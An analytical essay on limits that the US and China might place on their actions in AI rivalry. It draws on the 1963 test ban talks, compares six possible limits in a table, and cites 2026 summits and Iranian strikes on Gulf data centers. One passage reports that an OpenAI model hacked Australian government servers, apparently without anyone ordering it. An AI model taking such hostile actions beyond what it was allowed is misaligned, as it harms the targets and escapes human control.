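Rival governments that cannot agree on a limit to AI capabilities might still agree not to do certain things to each other. An action limit restricts what a state or company does, regardless of what its AI systems can do. The rule "do not bomb data centers" has the same form as "no gas", and nobody has to test a model to know whether a government has followed it.

### Three inspections or seven

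The test ban talks of 1963 show the difference between haggling over an amount and banning a category. Five inspections a year was an obvious compromise between the three the Soviets offered and the seven the Americans wanted, but neither leader had much room to change his number. In April, Khrushchev told the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three, believing the Americans would too, and that the Americans had then made him look foolish by asking for more. The Americans had already lowered their demand from eight or more, and President Kennedy needed a treaty that the Senate would approve.

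An example with invented numbers shows why no number of inspections stood out. If Soviet territory had 50 unexplained tremors a year and five were secret tests, inspectors who chose tremors at random would find at least one test 28% of the time with three inspections, 42% with five and 55% with seven. Each additional inspection improves the odds a little, but there is no number at which an unsafe treaty becomes safe, so a senator who accepted six could not easily explain why five would be too few.

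Banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water avoided the question of inspection, because each government could detect such tests from outside the other's territory. Negotiators settled the text in ten days in July 1963. But this category of tests had been just as conspicuous in 1959, when President Eisenhower proposed a ban on atmospheric tests, and in 1962, when the United States and Britain again offered a partial ban. Khrushchev turned both down. By 1963, the Cuban missile crisis and his quarrel with China had probably made him keener on a treaty. Like the 38th parallel in Korea, the category helped the two sides agree only once both wanted to stop.

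Governments can also agree on a number if they negotiate openly. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they then had to settle how to measure the yields. The treaty did not enter into force until 1990, and in the meantime American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit while seismologists disputed the officials' estimates.

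### Five questions for six limits

A limit on AI rivalry would need three features that the ban on atmospheric nuclear tests had. What the ban prohibited differed in kind from what it allowed, the other side could see a violation, and there was no obvious way to break the ban partially. Both sides also have to find a limit acceptable, and precedent helps each expect the other to keep it. The table applies these five criteria to six possible limits. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model.

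| Limit | Different in kind? | Visible to the other side? | Halfway versions | Acceptable to both? | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides on nuclear use | Yes | Hardly | AI supplies the warning or the advice | Yes | The 2024 US–Chinese statement |
| No physical attacks on data centers | Yes | Yes | Cutting power or cables | Probably, in peacetime | Mostly against it |
| No theft or sabotage of model weights | Yes | Often not | Copying a model through its answers | Favors the leader | A 2015 promise on trade secrets |
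| No AI-run cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Yes | The damage, but not always the attacker | Planting access for later use | Probably, in peacetime | A 2015 UN norm |
| No autonomous weapons | Only partly | Hardly | Many degrees of human control | Doubtful | A 2026 decision to draft rules |
| A halt to training or research | Only if total | Partly | Smaller or slower projects | Not to a confident leader | Very little |

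None of the six passes every test. The limits both governments would accept most readily are mostly ones they have little wish to break.

### Who decides to use a nuclear weapon

When Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Two months earlier in Seoul, China had declined to sign an international text with similar language.

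Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made such a statement before and that he saw no imminent risk of anyone giving AI control of nuclear weapons (White House, *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). He wanted to begin with a simple principle and build from there. He also distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons a country has and where it puts them, from risk reduction, which aims to prevent mistakes. Schelling would have recognized the distinction, since countries can agree on who decides to use nuclear weapons without counting them.

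Neither government can see whether the other keeps this limit, because outsiders can't tell what the software inside a command system controls. That matters less here than it would elsewhere, because a government that let a machine decide on nuclear war would endanger itself and so has its own reasons to keep a person in charge. Those reasons could weaken in a crisis. In wargames that Schneider and her colleagues ran, teams that knew their nuclear command systems were vulnerable were more inclined to automate them.

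The halfway cases, in which AI informs a decision that people make, are a bigger problem. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report about an analyst at US Special Operations Command who used a language model to write an intelligence report in the spring of 2026. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program, and American forces quickly prepared to intercept the ship. People would have given every order. If a similar error appeared in a warning of nuclear attack, a president could comply with the wording of the 2024 statement and still start a war because of a machine's mistake.

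Sullivan said he had no assurance that the next administration would carry the agreement forward. The general idea of human control has lasted, at least in speeches. When Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, he said that AI should always remain under human control (Xiong 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). That principle covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it is less useful as a limit because nobody could say what would count as breaking it.

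### What Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026

During Xi's state visit to Washington from September 23 to 25, the two governments agreed on ways to talk about AI but did not promise to refrain from anything. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists an AI dialogue, with its next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Nuclear launch decisions are not on the list. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and that American officials had announced the incident channel before it began.

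The governments even use different names for the talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua, however, used "AI" in its list.

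*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, describing the American aims on November 10, expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". It adds that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the Shenzhen summit.

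A channel for explaining incidents could still help limits on actions survive. In September, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers. *US v China* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, argued that this raised for the first time the prospect of AI systems taking hostile actions without a political decision. If an American model did this to a Chinese ministry, Washington would want to explain quickly that nobody had ordered it. A similar admission worked in 1950, after American jets attacked a Soviet airfield by mistake.

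For the channel to work, officials have to know when to call and what will happen next. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Each government would also have to believe the other's explanation, but a government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident.

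### Data centers under fire

A missile strike on a data center is much easier to recognize than a hacked server, and governments have already carried out such strikes. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) reported that one of Russia's early missile attacks in 2022 targeted a Ukrainian government data center. Ukraine had just changed its law to allow it to store government data abroad, and it moved much of the data to servers in other European countries. Russia has not fired missiles at those servers. NATO's border, rather than any rule about computers, seems to protect them.

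In 2026 Iran attacked commercial data centers in the Gulf. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argued in May that Washington had made them dual-use by using them for its military. On July 21 Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had hit Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* (2026) reported that satellite images supported the claim of a strike. By September, some customers had permanently lost data, according to Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026).

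Iran gave two reasons for attacking Amazon's data center in Bahrain. The Revolutionary Guards called the attack a response to American strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. The New York Sun reported that Iran also objected to the American military's use of AI on Amazon's platform. These reasons imply different limits. If the attack was a reprisal for the strikes, Washington could protect data centers by sparing nuclear plants, but if Iran was objecting to the military's use of AI, Washington would have to move its military work elsewhere.

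The United States and Iran were already exchanging attacks, so the American reaction to this strike is hard to separate from its reaction to the others. The war continued, and no government seems to have declared data centers off limits afterwards. CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) described them as targets, alongside refineries and oil exports, in a wider Iranian strategy of countering military strength by inflicting economic damage. On this evidence, belligerents regard data centers as ordinary economic targets.

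Iran's attack is a less discouraging precedent for the United States and China than it looks, because it hit buildings in a third country during a war. A Chinese missile that hit a data center in Virginia would be an attack on American soil, and the border is a much older and more conspicuous limit than any specific to AI. A rule against bombing data centers would therefore add little protection for those inside either country. It would matter more for servers that either country places abroad and for shared cables and power lines, where intermediate kinds of attack are possible. Such a rule would also conflict with the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which relies on the threat to disable a rival's dangerous projects.

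### Theft, sabotage and hacking

Stealing model weights differs in kind from building a model, but the victim may never find out, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Companies also have an obvious halfway option, which is to question a rival's model many times and train their own on the answers, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing in 2025.

The closest precedent is a 2015 promise by Xi and President Barack Obama that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies, though each could still spy for national security. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese intrusions into American companies around that time, but American officials later accused China of breaking the promise. The limit depended on the thief's purpose, which is hard to observe. Purpose would be even harder to observe in a theft of model weights, because the same file is valuable to a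 company and to an army.

Attacks on power grids, hospitals and water systems are easier to notice. In 2015 a group of UN experts from 20 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a norm against intentionally damaging another country's critical infrastructure in peacetime. In 2024, in Lima, Biden was still raising concerns with Xi about Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure. Much of the dispute is about hackers breaking into a system and keeping their access for later without damaging anything. The norm does not clearly cover this, but a government that discovers it may reasonably see it as preparation for war.

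Limiting a ban on power grid attacks to "AI-run" attacks would probably weaken it. Engineers can tell that a grid has failed, but they may not be able to tell whether a person or a program chose each step of the attack. A ban on damaging the grid by any means is simpler, and an attacker couldn't use the excuse that people did the hacking.

### Machines that kill and a halt to research

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human decisions. Everyone can see the attack, but the enemy cannot tell from a drone's wreckage whether a person approved the target. Human control also comes in many degrees. An officer may approve each shot, approve a list of targets, or choose an area and let the weapon search it.

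On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reported that experts have two years to draft a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States wanted a slower path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. A narrower limit might be easier to find. The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, which would still allow missile defenses. The 1995 protocol on lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently is a precedent for such a ban, and governments adopted it before those lasers were in wide use.

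A halt to AI training would be the strictest limit. "No training at all" is an all-or-none rule, but almost nobody proposes it. A halt to only the most advanced training would need a threshold, and rivals have so far failed to agree on similar thresholds. A rival could see a large data center but not what the computers inside were doing. Records of computer use would show more, but Daley argues that better AI would help inspectors use those records to infer secrets as well as detect violations.

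The Global Call for AI Red Lines, announced at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, combines several of these ideas. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. They asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organizers' examples include bans on delegating nuclear launch decisions to AI, on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, and on releasing cyberattack agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. Other examples are capability thresholds, such as a system's ability to copy or significantly improve itself without human permission. Governments would need tests to tell whether anyone had crossed these thresholds. The deadline is now weeks away, and the Geneva drafters have two more years for their work alone.

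### Whether such limits would hold

A ban on acts that nobody can trace is hard to enforce. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government gains 10 points by breaking a limit and loses 30 if it is identified and retaliated against. On average, it benefits from breaking the limit unless the chance of being identified is above one in three. A government that bombs a data center will almost certainly be identified, but one that copies a set of weights may well escape detection. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly built a vast program to make them, so a simple, all-or-none rule is not enough when violations can be hidden. Deniability can help keep a violation from escalating into a wider conflict, as it did with the Soviet pilots in Korea, but it does not prevent the violation itself.

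Civilian and military uses also overlap, as Iran's complaint about Amazon showed. One simple answer is to protect every data center, so that nobody has to classify them, but then a country at war would have to spare computers used to help kill its soldiers. The alternative is to keep military computing in separate buildings, much as Pakistan has separated its conventional missiles from its nuclear ones. That would cost more, and it would work only if the enemy believed the two were really separate.

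Another objection is that the rivals could keep every action limit while their systems grew more dangerous. Similarly, the 1963 test ban treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, which was one of its purposes, but it did not stop the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out about twice as many nuclear tests after signing it as before, nearly all of them underground. Defenders of action limits can reply that the limits are meant only to keep the rivalry from turning into a war. This is a good answer if each country believes it can live with being behind. But a government that expects its rival's next model to leave it powerless has a reason to attack the rival's data center, whatever it has promised.

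The limits also affect the two countries unequally. A ban on stealing weights favors whichever country has the best model, while a halt to training favors the one that is behind. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint in developing the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. Whether they are right depends on what a country would gain by racing alone. Suppose a government gets 4 points if both hold back, 2 if both race, 3 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. It should hold back if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so, and a conspicuous limit could make it that confident. If racing alone is worth 5 instead, it should race whatever it expects the other to do. Trump's remark about preserving the American lead suggests that he thinks the payoffs resemble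 the second case.

The rivals could try to trade one limit for another, as the two sides in Korea tacitly exchanged the safety of Manchuria for that of Japan. China might give up stealing weights if the United States eased its restrictions on selling advanced chips. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi has long opposed these restrictions and that they remained in dispute at Shenzhen. But the two governments would then have to settle which chips and how many, so they would again be bargaining over quantities.
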